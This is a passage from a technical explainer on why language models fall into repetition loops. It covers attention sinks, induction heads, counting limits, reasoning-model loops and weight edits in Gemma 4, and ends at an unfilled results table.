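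This suggests that the artificial loops resembled natural ones closely enough for the model to learn from them, but any repetitive text might have worked just as well. Training another copy of the model on loops made by pasting the same sentence many times would show whether loops made by steering the features work better.

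## What happens when one word is repeated hundreds of times

In a repeated phrase, an induction head can find the earlier place that matches the current position. In a run of one token, such as "company" several hundred times, every earlier copy matches equally well, but the same token follows each, so the right continuation is obvious. Yet some models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually stop and drift into unrelated text, which has sometimes included passages from their training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 among these models and traces the failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

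### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it must always attend to something. An induction head, for example, has nothing to match when the current token is new. Such heads put most of their spare attention on the first token, which every later position can attend to. Researchers call a token that collects attention in this way an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in a sample of web text. The paper reports the same behaviour in Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-2 models.

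The first token also has an unusually large residual stream vector. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), the extreme values first appear after the second layer in Llama 2 7B. From the third layer on, attention concentrates on the two tokens that have them.

Attending to the first token adds very little to a head's output, even though the token's vector is so large. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the key and the value that a head computes from this token are both small. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and it attracts attention because of its direction. The value is what the head copies, so a small value means that the head copies almost nothing.

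Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models learn sinks to avoid mixing too much information between tokens. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, so over many layers the vectors could become too alike. A head that attends to the sink leaves the current vector nearly unchanged.

### How a run comes to look like a first token

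Llama 2's position encoding gives a head the distance between two tokens but not the position of either one in the text, so the model must identify the first token another way. Yona and colleagues found that heads in its first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. A single neuron in the first feed-forward layer perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

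In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" activate on the marked vector and add very large values to it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a similar process in many models, and finds that a full stop or line break can also become a sink when heads at its position attend mainly to that same position.

A long run of one word can produce the same mark. Suppose that a text has k other tokens followed by n copies of a word. Let v be the value vector for the word, v_j the one for the other token j, and a_j the attention that the last copy gives to token j. The copies receive the rest of the attention, so the head's output is

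Σ_(j≤k) a_j v_j + (1 − Σ_(j≤k) a_j) v = v + Σ_(j≤k) a_j (v_j − v)

If the word were alone at the start of a text, the output would be exactly v. Here the output differs only by the final sum, which shrinks as the copies take up more of the attention. If a head gives each of five other tokens 100 times as much attention as each copy, those five tokens get 98% of the attention with 10 copies, but only 10% with 4,500.

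Yona and colleagues proved that as a word is repeated more times, the vector of its last copy approaches in every layer the vector the word would have on its own. They also compared these two vectors in Llama 2, repeating "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla" up to 500 times each. The outputs of the first attention layer clearly converged.

The first layer therefore marks later copies as if each were the first token of a text. These copies activate the sink neurons, their vectors grow to nearly the size of the first token's, and heads in later layers attend to them as they normally would to a sink. The table shows how many repeats this took in four models, with layers numbered from zero.

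| Model | Repeats needed to produce a sink | Layer of the sink neurons | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

To find these neurons, the researchers ranked neurons by how much they add to the first token's vector, then set the top candidates to zero. This shrank the vectors of the first token and the repeated tokens, so these neurons cause the large vectors.

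It is less clear how the extra sinks make a model drift, but the convergence result suggests one explanation. If the last copy's vector matched that of the word alone, the model would predict whatever might follow that word at the start of a text, because the vector would contain no information about the user's request for more copies.

The account also has exceptions. Yona and colleagues saw the preference for different tokens only in Llama 2, so the other models may mark the first token differently. Even in Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce sinks. The proof applies to any word, but only as the number of repetitions approaches infinity, so it does not guarantee a sink at any practical length.

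Sink neurons usually mark the start of a text, but a contrast score measured on a long run of one word could rank them among the top repetition neurons. Hiraoka and Inui probably avoided this problem because they measured only the first 30 tokens after a repetition began.

### The corrective patch

Setting the sink neurons to zero everywhere would also remove the normal sink at the first token, which models need to write fluently. Yona and colleagues instead took the activation of neuron 7890 in Llama 2 at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and used this value at every later position, including those of newly generated tokens. The first token kept its own activation.

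Their evidence that the patch prevents drift is example outputs rather than a success rate. To check for side effects, they ran five standard benchmarks on three models, adapting the patch to each model. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
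| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science questions) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five benchmarks, possibly because the patch also prevents full stops and line breaks from becoming sinks, and those sinks may be useful in ordinary text. The benchmark results do not include Llama 3.

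### Why averages hide the number of repeats

If the vectors for runs of n and n + 1 copies both approach the vector for a single word, they also approach each other. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved a similar result in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They showed that repeating the last token of a text once more changes the model's final vector less and less as the text gets longer, an effect they call representational collapse. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance.

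The reason is that attention takes an average. If a head attends equally to n copies of a word with value v, its output is

(v + v + … + v) / n = v

When an attention head averages n identical copies of a value vector v, the result is v, whatever the value of n. Unequal weights give the same result because they still add up to one. Adding the copies without dividing would give nv, which depends on n, but a head cannot do that.

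A different token at the start of the text gives the head some information about the number. If that token has value b and gets as much attention as each copy, the output is

(b + nv) / (n + 1) = v + (b − v) / (n + 1)

The output depends on the number of copies, n, but only slightly when n is large. With single numbers in place of vectors, v = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1.0909 for 10 copies and 1.0833 for 11, a difference of about 0.008. Between 100 and 101 copies, the difference is less than 0.0001.

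Computers also round these numbers. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. In this example, 13 and 14 copies would both round to 1 + 9/128, and any run of more than 255 copies would round to exactly 1. Later layers could not recover the number of copies from that output. Real models have many heads and some information about position, so they can lose the difference between two counts at other lengths.

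Barbero and colleagues compared the final vectors Gemma 7B produced for a string of 1s and for the same string with one more 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. With random digits, the vectors took more digits to converge. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

The researchers found related failures in Google's larger Gemini 1.5. When they asked the model for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. According to their analysis, an early token can influence the final vector through every later position, while the last token can do so only through its own. Replacing the ones with alternating ones and zeros also helped, as did a hint that the digit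 might not be a 1. The researchers measured convergence in Gemma, not Gemini, so its role in Gemini's errors is an inference.

### Counting repeats in recent models

Gemini 1.5 was also poor at counting the ones in a string, and its most common answer for long strings was 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it was estimating the number from the string's general appearance.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models released between 2023 and 2026. They asked each model, without tools, how many times a letter occurred in a list such as "a, a, a", and lengthened the list one item at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the maximum was 627. By release year, the medians were 35 for 2023 (only four models), 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025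 and 56 for 2026.

| Model | Counting capacity without reasoning | Counting capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |

Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is much larger, so newer models are not always better at this. Reasoning does not reliably help either. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although the typical model generated 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that writing down a running total helps little when the items are identical, because the model cannot tell which item the total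 had reached.

Convergence may explain part of the limit. The commas in these lists break up the run, much as they did in Gemma. When Dai and Fan separated the letters with only spaces, which is closer to a pure run, capacity fell in 15 of the 16 models they tested through an online service and in all six they ran themselves. Llama 3.3 70B's capacity, for instance, fell from 32 items to 11. But separating the items with a section sign (§) lowered its capacity to 8, so the separator matters for other reasons too.

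Other results suggest that convergence is not the main cause. Models did worse on lists that mixed the target with other items, and Dai and Fan conclude that long runs of identical tokens are not what limits counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a total exactly 100 too low once it passed its limit of about 350 items. But when asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on lists of up to 479 items. It could not have done this if it had been unable to distinguish n items from n + 1 throughout. However, the model reasons before answering, so it may have worked out the digit in its written reasoning.

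Dai and Fan also trained probes to estimate the count from the residual streams of the six models they ran themselves. Beyond each model's limit, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. The early layers therefore retain some information about the count even though the model doesn't answer correctly.

Small models can miscount lists far too short to produce the sinks that Yona and colleagues describe. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models to count ten copies of "apple". Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B version answered 14. In both, a probe could read the correct number from the residual stream, but a late feed-forward layer shifted the prediction to a wrong one. Replacing this layer's output with its average on lists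 of different words changed the 3B model's answer to 11. Setting the layer's output to zero in the 1B model left the answer at 8, so other components must also contribute to the error.

A list with more copies of a word is also longer, so a probe for the count could succeed by detecting the prompt's length instead. Dai and Fan used mixed lists to separate the two, and they could read the count and the length independently.

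Long runs also disrupt tasks other than counting. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports that text-to-speech systems said repeated items the right number of times in 18% of tests with six or more items, compared with 94% for varied items. Dai and Fan also asked two language models to copy their lists, which requires no counting. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make errors similar to their counting errors.

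## Why a repetition, once begun, tends to continue

A model predicts each token from the text before it, including its own output. Once it has repeated a sentence, the copy becomes part of that text and makes another copy more likely. Researchers broadly agree that this feedback occurs, but disagree about which components sustain it, what starts it and how much of it comes from the training data.

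### Self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback in a 16-layer transformer trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They pasted up to 100 copies of a sentence after the original and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

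One earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that greedy decoding would choose both kept rising until they reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even with random strings, so a sentence doesn't have to make sense for the model to keep repeating it. Sentences that were more probable to begin with reached a high ceiling after only a few copies. Greedy decoding writes highly probable sentences, which helps explain why it is prone to loops.

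The researchers suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. The way attention is divided among tokens could explain why the effect grows and then levels off. Suppose that an induction head gives each earlier "oranges" 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, and gives the attention sink at the start of the text 100 times that of an ordinary token. With one earlier copy of the sentence, "oranges" gets about 16% of the attention. With five copies it gets 46%, and with 20 it gets 71%. The share cannot exceed 87%, because each copy also adds three ordinary tokens. The weights are invented, but others would give a curve of the same general shape.

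Self-reinforcement also affects how likely random sampling is to break a loop. If a loop is 25 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the chance of sampling another exact copy is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. At 0.99 per token the chance is 78%, and at 0.999 it is 98%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to end a loop in its first few cycles than after the probabilities have stopped rising.

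### Two routes to the same loop

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) made Pythia models produce the same loop from two kinds of prompt. Because the repeated words were identical, any difference inside the model had to come from the prompt.

In one experiment, Pythia-1.4B used greedy decoding to continue 16,000 sentences from a general collection of text, each cut to its first 50 characters. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases, and each of these cases supplied two prompts. The ordinary-text prompt was the original opening plus anything the model wrote before the loop began. The matching repetition prompt contained only the looping passage, written twice. In one case, the passage began partway through a sentence about ruthenium complexes being better catalysts than iridium complexes.

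After ordinary text, the model gave the loop's tokens a high probability from the start. After explicit repetition, the probability began much lower and rose steeply, and the entropy of its predictions dropped rapidly after the second cycle. By the later cycles, the model was highly confident in both conditions.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers made the prompts. They kept an ordinary-text prompt only if greedy decoding from it entered the loop, so every token in the loop was already the model's top prediction. The repetition prompt leaves out the text that made those tokens likely, so the model has only the copies to predict from.

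To see which attention heads favoured the loop, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to a prediction over the vocabulary. They then compared the next token in the loop with the likeliest token that would break it:

contrast = p(loop token) − p(rival token)

A positive value favours continuing the loop. (The paper's formula applies the softmax last, which can never give a negative number, so this version is reconstructed from the reported values.) Four attention heads in Pythia-1.4B stood out.

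| Head | After ordinary text | After explicit repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 head 4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then declines | Strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
| Layer 9 head 9 | Jumps at the second cycle, then declines slowly | Falls after the second cycle, eventually below 0 |
| Layer 8 head 12 | Settles near 0.15 | Negative |
| Layer 10 head 2 | Never above 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

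The first two heads take part in both conditions. After ordinary text, they contribute little until the second cycle, when the context contains two identical passages. The repetition prompt contains two such passages from the start. The researchers suggest that a loop can start for other reasons and then trigger the same copying as explicit repetition.

Among the remaining heads, many favoured the loop to some degree after ordinary text, and none opposed it much. After explicit repetition, most were close to zero and a few opposed the loop, with contrasts as low as −0.18. With each cycle, more heads opposed it, and their opposition grew stronger. Copy-suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, would behave this way, since they lower the score of a token that the model already predicts and that has occurred before. But no such opposition appears in the later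 cycles after ordinary text, where the model is just as confident, so copy suppression can't be the whole explanation.

These contrasts describe what each head's output would predict by itself. The researchers did not ablate the heads, so the loops might continue without them. The division between the two conditions also varies by model. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions, while Pythia-6.9B showed a pattern more like that of the 1.4B model. The 6.9B results are less certain because the researchers ran that model at reduced numerical precision.

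Mahaut and Franzon then replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but the model often repeated different words. When they added more copies to the prompt, the conditions differed. After explicit repetition, the model kept producing almost the same loop as under greedy decoding, even at high values of p. After ordinary text, it still tended to repeat itself, but the repeated passage varied more.

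One pair of prompts came from a film download site. Given two copies of a line offering a Mortal Kombat film, the model repeated that line at every value of p. Given a line offering a Justice League film instead, it entered the Mortal Kombat loop under greedy decoding and a Justice League loop at p = 0.2, but wrote an ordinary sentence about superhero films at p = 0.6. Small changes in sampling therefore seem to change which loop the model enters after ordinary text, but not its tendency to enter one. However, the measure of repetition is generous because it counts any output with even one repeat.

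### Induction head toxicity

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attributing loops to a single cause. They argue that induction heads come to dominate the prediction during repetition, leaving other heads with little influence. They use "toxicity" to mean this dominance, not offensive text.

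To find the heads, they used activation patching on strings of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end. In the altered run, a random token replaces B. A head's importance is the share of B's lost score that patching in its original output restores:

I = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_original − ℓ_altered)

Here ℓ is the logit of B in each run. The researchers classed the top 2% of heads as induction heads and defined the toxicity ratio τ as their share of the total:

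τ = Σ_(induction heads) |I| / Σ_(all heads) |I|

They call a model toxic at any step where τ is at least 0.65.

The main test compared Qwen2.5 7B's responses when asked to repeat a token 512 times with its answers to exam questions. The ratio rose sharply during the repetition and stayed fairly low on the exam questions. Entropy also fell much faster when τ was above the threshold. These results fit the theory, but they do not separate useful copying from runaway copying, because the model was asked to copy. Comparing τ before and after the 512th copy would show whether it rises when the model should stop.

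The ratio τ also cannot show that other heads lose influence. If the induction heads' scores add up to 2 and those of all other heads also add up to 2, τ is 0.5. If the induction heads' total then rises to 6, τ rises to 0.75, even though the other heads contribute as much as before. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't show that they lose influence either, since it assumes that induction heads dominate the scores and derives the fall in entropy from that assumption.

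Wang and colleagues also deny that these loops are a failure to count. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All of them mostly wrote too many copies, and the excess grew sharply as the requested number increased. But miscounting could also produce this excess, because long runs of one token are hard for models to count, and a model that has lost count cannot reliably stop at the right place. The effect of word frequency is better evidence for their view. Models fell into loops sooner with common tokens and often stopped early with rare ones, which a limit on counting would not by itself explain.

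The paper's remedy is to divide each induction head's output by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step. With a natural logarithm, this reduces the head's output to about 16% of its normal size by step 512. The paper claims that the model then accurately follows requests for up to 512 repeats, but its comparison of scaling methods lists the model's output for the 512-repeat request as 118.9 tokens. If that figure is right, the change stops the loop but also makes the model stop far too early. Halving the heads' output at every step did not stop the loop.

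The theory may be right about one of the two routes that Mahaut and Franzon describe, the one that follows explicit repetition. A few heads produce most of the repetition there, and Wang and colleagues induced only that kind of loop. After ordinary text, many heads promote the loop, so there is little for the induction heads to crowd out. Repetition neurons also don't seem simply to follow the induction heads, since *Repetition Neurons* found no strong match between the layers of the two in Pythia or Llama 3.2.

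### Repetition as a fallback

Models may also repeat themselves when they lack the knowledge to continue. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, describe repetition as one of three fallbacks in this situation, along with degenerate text and hallucination (stating something false). They compared models within the same family and found that the fallback shifted from repetition to degenerate text, and then to hallucination, as models were made larger, trained on more text or instruction-tuned.

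The order reversed within a single output, where even the best models went from hallucinations to degenerate text and finally to repetition as uncertainty increased. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations, which are harder to detect. A model that stops looping under random sampling may therefore still lack the information it needs.

The high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured may be compatible with this account. They extended each ordinary-text prompt up to the point where the loop began, so their measurements start after any period of uncertainty. A model can also make confident predictions when it lacks the relevant facts. For example, a model that has learned little about a crater might still give a very high probability to a bland sentence about the crater's location, and then to the same sentence again. Researchers could test the fallback account by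 comparing a model's internal activity during loops that follow questions it can answer with its activity during loops that follow similar questions it can't.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which gives them many chances to loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

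Distillation trains a student model on text written by a teacher. The student OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause. Most models also looped more on harder problems, which is consistent with the fallback account. The OpenThinker3 student looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

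The researchers explain how such errors could lead to loops with a simple case. At some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. Suppose the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the right one. Training then leads it to match the overall frequencies, which gives each of the five steps

0.7 / 5 = 0.14

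and still gives 0.3 to restating the fact. Under greedy decoding the student restates the fact, returns to the same point and restates it again. The teacher would have moved on. Sampling gets the student moving, but the right step still has only a 14% chance, so its reasoning remains longer than it should be.

The team reproduced this in small transformers trained to find a path through a star-shaped graph. From the centre, the model had to choose the branch that led to a given end point. The first step was hard to learn, while returning to the start was easy. On the harder graphs, models looped often at low temperature, where sampling stays close to the model's top choice, and much less at higher temperatures.

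A second mechanism can cause loops even when no step is difficult. If two steps are equally good but the student learns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, greedy decoding chooses the first every time the model returns to a similar point. In one of the contest problems, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped while still attempting a solution. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

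Pipis and colleagues measured the models' outputs and probabilities, not individual neurons or heads. When they had the teacher continue from text the student had written just before its final loop, the teacher made substantial progress and did not loop, so the text before a loop does not make every model loop. In their view, learning errors start a loop, and growing confidence in the repeated passage then reinforces it.

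### Internal states before and during a loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish numerical loops, in which the model repeats a block of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats a piece of reasoning. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, including long divisions, square roots, paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

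Base models and reasoning models both produced numerical loops, but statement loops were mostly limited to reasoning models. For example, the base version of Qwen3 8B had 20.6% numerical loops and 1.7% statement loops, while the reasoning version had 18.9% and 10.4%. This suggests that training a model to reason adds a new way to start a loop. Some repeated digits are correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats "142857" forever, so a repeated block in a long division is a failure only if the digits are wrong or the model should have stopped.

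Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and looping, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. The published figures suggest that the effect of size depends on the model family. In Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the combined loop rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, it stayed between 27% and 31%.

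When the distilled Qwen 14B began to loop, its entropy fell abruptly towards zero. Its internal vectors for the same token in successive cycles, such as the "But" that opened a repeated paragraph, became nearly identical after several cycles. Simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors of this model and of Qwen3 8B could tell looping text from normal text about 99% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive if copies from the same loop appear in both the training and the test examples, since some test vectors would then be almost the same as those used in training.

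Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer vectors in each sentence and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups of similar meaning. The model began to cycle through the same groups before it repeated any sentence word for word. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce a new attempt, also became more frequent and received more attention just before verbatim repetition began. The researchers argue that this attention drives the model into the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses shows an association, which could also arise because a model that is stuck makes many new attempts.

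Once a loop is under way, according to the paper, attention has a V shape, concentrated on the start of the text and on the most recent tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, report something similar in models writing long outputs. Some attention heads lock onto a short stretch at the end of the text, which consists of copies once a loop has begun. The researchers explain why this can be stable. With rotary position encoding, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. If the loop has a length of P tokens and the model's vectors repeat with it, then the attention score s between positions t and i satisfies

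s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

The head therefore receives almost the same pattern in each cycle and produces almost the same output. This explains why a loop persists after the vectors have started repeating, but not how it begins.

The paper also attributes loops to the key-value cache, which stores earlier attention calculations so that a program doesn't have to redo them at every step. The cache can cause a loop only when its space is limited, because a complete cache gives the same results as calculating everything again. When space runs out, many programs discard the tokens that have received the least attention. In a loop the copies receive the most, so the program keeps them and discards the varied text that might have led the model out.

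LoopGuard, the proposed remedy, detects loops by checking for low token variety, highly compressible text and a long run of confident predictions. When a loop persists, it removes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the opening instructions, a thin sample of the earlier text and some recent tokens from outside the loop. On tests meant to provoke loops, this reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points.

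That is stronger evidence for self-reinforcement than a recording of attention, because the intervention removes the copies. But LoopGuard also removes some other text, so removing an equal number of tokens from outside the loop would be a useful control.

### Loops of ideas and verbatim loops

A model that reconsiders the same failed approach in new words is not copying an exact sequence, so a strict induction head has little to match. Learning errors of the kind Pipis and colleagues describe could produce this repetition without copying, because the model faces a similar choice each time and makes it the same way. Heads that match meanings instead of exact tokens might also contribute. Olsson and colleagues found heads that match both, but neither study of reasoning models tested whether such heads are involved.

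As the wording of successive attempts becomes more alike, exact matches appear and self-reinforcement can take over. The order that Duan and colleagues observed fits this account, as does the late arrival of the two shared heads in Pythia-1.4B. If so, the two kinds of loop begin differently but share the mechanism that sustains the later, verbatim stage. Researchers could test this by disabling the induction heads at two points in the same response. If the account is right, disabling them after verbatim repetition begins should often break the loop, while disabling them earlier should leave the model repeating the same idea in different words.

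### Training data and weights

Training data affects a model's output only through the weights, so explanations based on the data and explanations based on attention heads or neurons can both be true. The dispute is over how much of the difference between models is due to the data.

Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition in Repetition Out* that models repeat themselves because of repetition in their training data. As Vera Zúñiga describes their work, they sorted the text of five datasets by how repetitive it was and trained GPT-2 models on each part. Repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output. To show that the link is causal, they randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training.

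Li and colleagues also tested an older theory that attributes loops to "high-inflow" words, those likely to follow many different words. One remedy based on this theory merges pairs containing such words. Merging only the repetitive pairs worked as well as merging all of them, while merging the same number at random worked less well. They conclude that several apparent causes of loops can be explained by whether training penalises repetition in the data.

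The repetition in a model's training data need not resemble the loops the model produces. In the training data of the model that Xu and colleagues studied, only about 0.02% of sentences were consecutive repeats, yet the model readily repeated whole sentences. Perhaps it learned to copy the names and phrases that recur in Wikipedia articles, and this copying extended to sentences.

Xu's team also reduced loops by training the model on more repetition. They filled texts with copies of one sentence and changed the training objective so that each copy should be less probable than the last. For a token with probability p_n in copy n, the loss is

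−log(1 − |p_n − λ p_(n−1)|)

which is lowest when p_n equals λ times p_(n−1). With λ = 0.5, for instance, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. The method reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. What matters, then, is how training treats repeated text as well as how much of it there is.

Vera Zúñiga approached the question from the other side by comparing 17 finished models. He gave each model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, dropped the oldest token and continued:

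x_(t+1) = argmax p(x | x_(t−1), x_t)

He ran each model from 96 starting pairs and measured φ, the share of runs that ended with the model producing one token forever. Eight of the 17 models had what he calls a funnel, in which at least 30% of the starts got stuck this way and at least 30% ended at the same token.

Models of similar size trained on the same text can differ in whether they are funnels. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo 125M are transformers trained on a collection called The Pile, but Pythia-160M had a φ of 0.43 and GPT-Neo 125M had 0.05. Pythia models were funnels at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo models were not at sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion. Most of these models, including the two larger GPT-Neo models, ended up most often at the same token, a line break. The Pythia models then produced another line break, while the GPT-Neo models produced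 a different token.

This cannot refute Li and colleagues, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. Li and colleagues changed the training data and observed the effect, whereas he compared models whose builders also made different choices about tokenizers, training schedules and data order, any of which could explain the gap. A difference between two models trained on one corpus shows that something besides the corpus matters, but changing the corpus could still affect either model.

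He also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on a copy of The Pile with near-duplicates removed, and φ barely changed (0.46 and 0.43). But the cleaned copy was smaller, so training went through it almost one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition the cleaning had removed.

The two-token window limits the comparison further. A model given only two tokens can't detect that a sentence has occurred five times, so self-reinforcement over longer passages can't occur. The window also makes loops inevitable. There are finitely many pairs of tokens, and each pair always leads to the same next one, so every run eventually repeats a pair and then cycles. A low φ can therefore mean that a model settles into a longer cycle rather than avoiding loops. When the window grew to 16 tokens, φ fell to zero in four of the six models tested, and adding a nine-token prefix changed φ greatly.

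A better test would be to train the Pythia and GPT-Neo designs on the same sets of more and less repetitive text, then count loops in outputs of normal length. If both designs looped more after training on the more repetitive text, and one looped more than the other whatever the training text, then data and design would both have an effect, and comparing the differences would show which effect was larger.

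## Editing a few components to stop loops in Gemma 4

The experiments on repetition neurons changed a model's activations while it was running. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed the weights permanently, then counted loops in complete answers. They tested four versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models: E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B, from smallest to largest. All four sometimes loop when a user asks for a long factual list.

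### Three ways to fail at a list

When asked to list the 88 modern constellations, E2B gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. The numbering continued correctly to 88, so no two lines were identical. The researchers call this a soft loop. With reasoning turned off, it happened in seven of eight attempts, though the repeated constellation was not always the same.

In a tight loop, the model repeats a short passage word for word. While listing the episodes of *The Wire*, 31B kept repeating the title "The Detail". A third failure, doom looping, appears mainly in longer outputs. The model repeatedly expresses doubt about the same fact and revises it, often in new words, without settling on an answer.

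A program detected the first two kinds. It reported a tight loop if the output ended with at least three copies of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens, and a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines were the same apart from their list numbers. Of 81 outputs judged by people, it caught 36 of the 44 repetitive ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37. It doesn't count self-correction whose wording keeps changing, so a model can have few detected loops and still never finish its answer.

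### Searching for components to edit

The researchers began with one looping output from each model. They set the output of each layer's attention half or feed-forward half to zero in turn, and measured how this changed the probability of the next token in the loop. This suggested which layers to examine. Within a layer, they ranked the neurons by a gradient-times-activation score:

Δ_n = −Σ_i a_n(i) · ∂ log p(t) / ∂a_n(i)

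Here a_n(i) is the activation of neuron n at position i, and p(t) is the probability of the loop token t. The derivative measures how a small increase in the activation affects the token's log-probability. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the neuron currently adds to that log-probability, and the minus sign turns this into the change expected if the activation were set to zero. A neuron with a negative score therefore promotes the loop, and one with a positive score opposes it. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 at one position, its score there is −0.6, so setting the activation to zero should reduce the token's probability to about 55% of its former value.

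One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron. The estimate assumes the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Integrated gradients, which Wang, Li and colleagues used on looping translations, avoid this assumption but take more computation.

The 26B model needed a different score because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers ranked experts by how much more often the router chose them during a loop than before it. The router chose the top three for less than 6% of tokens before the loop and more than 60% during it.

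Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to find candidates. To choose between them, they edited the weights and generated complete answers to eight list prompts, eight times each with reasoning and eight times without. They edited a neuron by multiplying its output vector by a constant. Zero removes the neuron's contribution, a number above 1 amplifies it, and a negative number reverses it, so a neuron that promoted the loop now opposes it.

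| Model | Selected edit | Loops on the prompts used for selection (of 128) | Loops on held-out prompts (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
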